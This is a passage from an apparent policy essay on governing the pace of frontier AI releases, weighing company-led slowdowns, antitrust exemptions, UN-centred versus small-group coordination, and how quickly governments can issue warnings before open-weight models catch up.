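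Others object to letting a company decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when it asked for a slowdown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Embedded evaluators could help verify that pacing, but they cannot make a company keep its promise.

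#### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that agree to slow down together could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The argument for an antitrust exemption is that one company's delay has little effect on the combined pace of releases. If Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks, OpenAI and Google together would release about one leading model in that time.

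In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". An agreement on safety could also help the largest companies protect their position against newcomers. A law setting the same waiting period for every company could avoid both problems, because the companies would not need to agree on one themselves. The United States has no such law, and passing one would take time.

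Bengio thinks the companies exaggerate how hard it is for them to slow down. "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he told the Security Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He also called for frontier AI licensing, which would let a public authority hold back a model even if its developer objected.

### The case for the UN and the case for small groups

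China and many developing countries want the UN at the centre of AI governance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), a Chinese-led report with contributors from several other countries, argues that no country can contain AI's risks within its borders. It also argues that technology controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate.

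Much of the case for the UN is about who gets a say. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) count 118 countries that existing initiatives leave out. They concede that the OECD and G7 can move faster on technical standards, but argue that rules made in those groups would reflect the interests of the few countries and companies that lead in AI.

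Supporters of small groups point to the UN's difficulty in reaching agreement. Chatham House warns that consensus talks can weaken a text until everyone accepts it. The United States has little reason to accept international limits on its companies because it can regulate them itself. China will not let outsiders inspect confidential model weights. A small group could start without either country.

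*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls on committed states, scientific institutions and companies to begin building an international AI agency. The agency would support common safety tests and incident reporting, but would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall support the UN but write that "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis". Altman has instead proposed a forum led by the United States. They think this would be better than leaving each country to improvise, but object that it leaves out the UN.

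The US government's rejection of global governance limits what either approach can do before a release. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that a few AI companies and the governments that host them hold the "brakes". A coalition without the United States could prepare defences and agree on tests, but it could not hold back an American model. The US government has accepted narrower cooperation, including the incident channel with China.

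### Whether speed settles the dispute

Speed is a strong argument for small groups when governments must decide before a model is released. Only a few governments can influence the developer, so including others would cause delay without increasing that influence. The argument is weaker when governments need to prepare defences, because attackers can look for countries that have none.

Suppose ten countries order their water companies to disconnect within 8 days of a model's release, but the other 183 UN members learn of the danger only on day 100. The ten countries act in time to protect themselves, but this doesn't help the others until they share what they know. If open-weight models catch up after four months, the other countries have about 20 days left to prepare. A warning on day 8 would have given them about 112.

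Those who decide quickly also have to persuade people who had no part in the decision. The order against Fable 5 took about a day, but it led allied governments to question whether they could rely on American models. If a small group acts quickly mainly to protect its own members, other countries may be less willing to follow its advice or share their findings with it.

The two kinds of body could therefore divide the work. Chatham House considers consensus-based settings too slow for an emergency, but thinks they can develop a common language that diplomats later use in private channels. All UN members could agree in advance on what counts as an AI incident and who should receive a warning, and a small group could then issue the warning within days. At the Security Council, Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop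 biological weapons.

This arrangement still requires the United States and China to accept the common rules, and a text both would accept might be too vague to act as a trigger. Chesterman doubts that major international institutions change without a crisis. The Assembly session that may reconsider the mandates of the UN's two AI bodies opens in September 2027. At the recent pace, the three leading companies would release about 11 more models before then.
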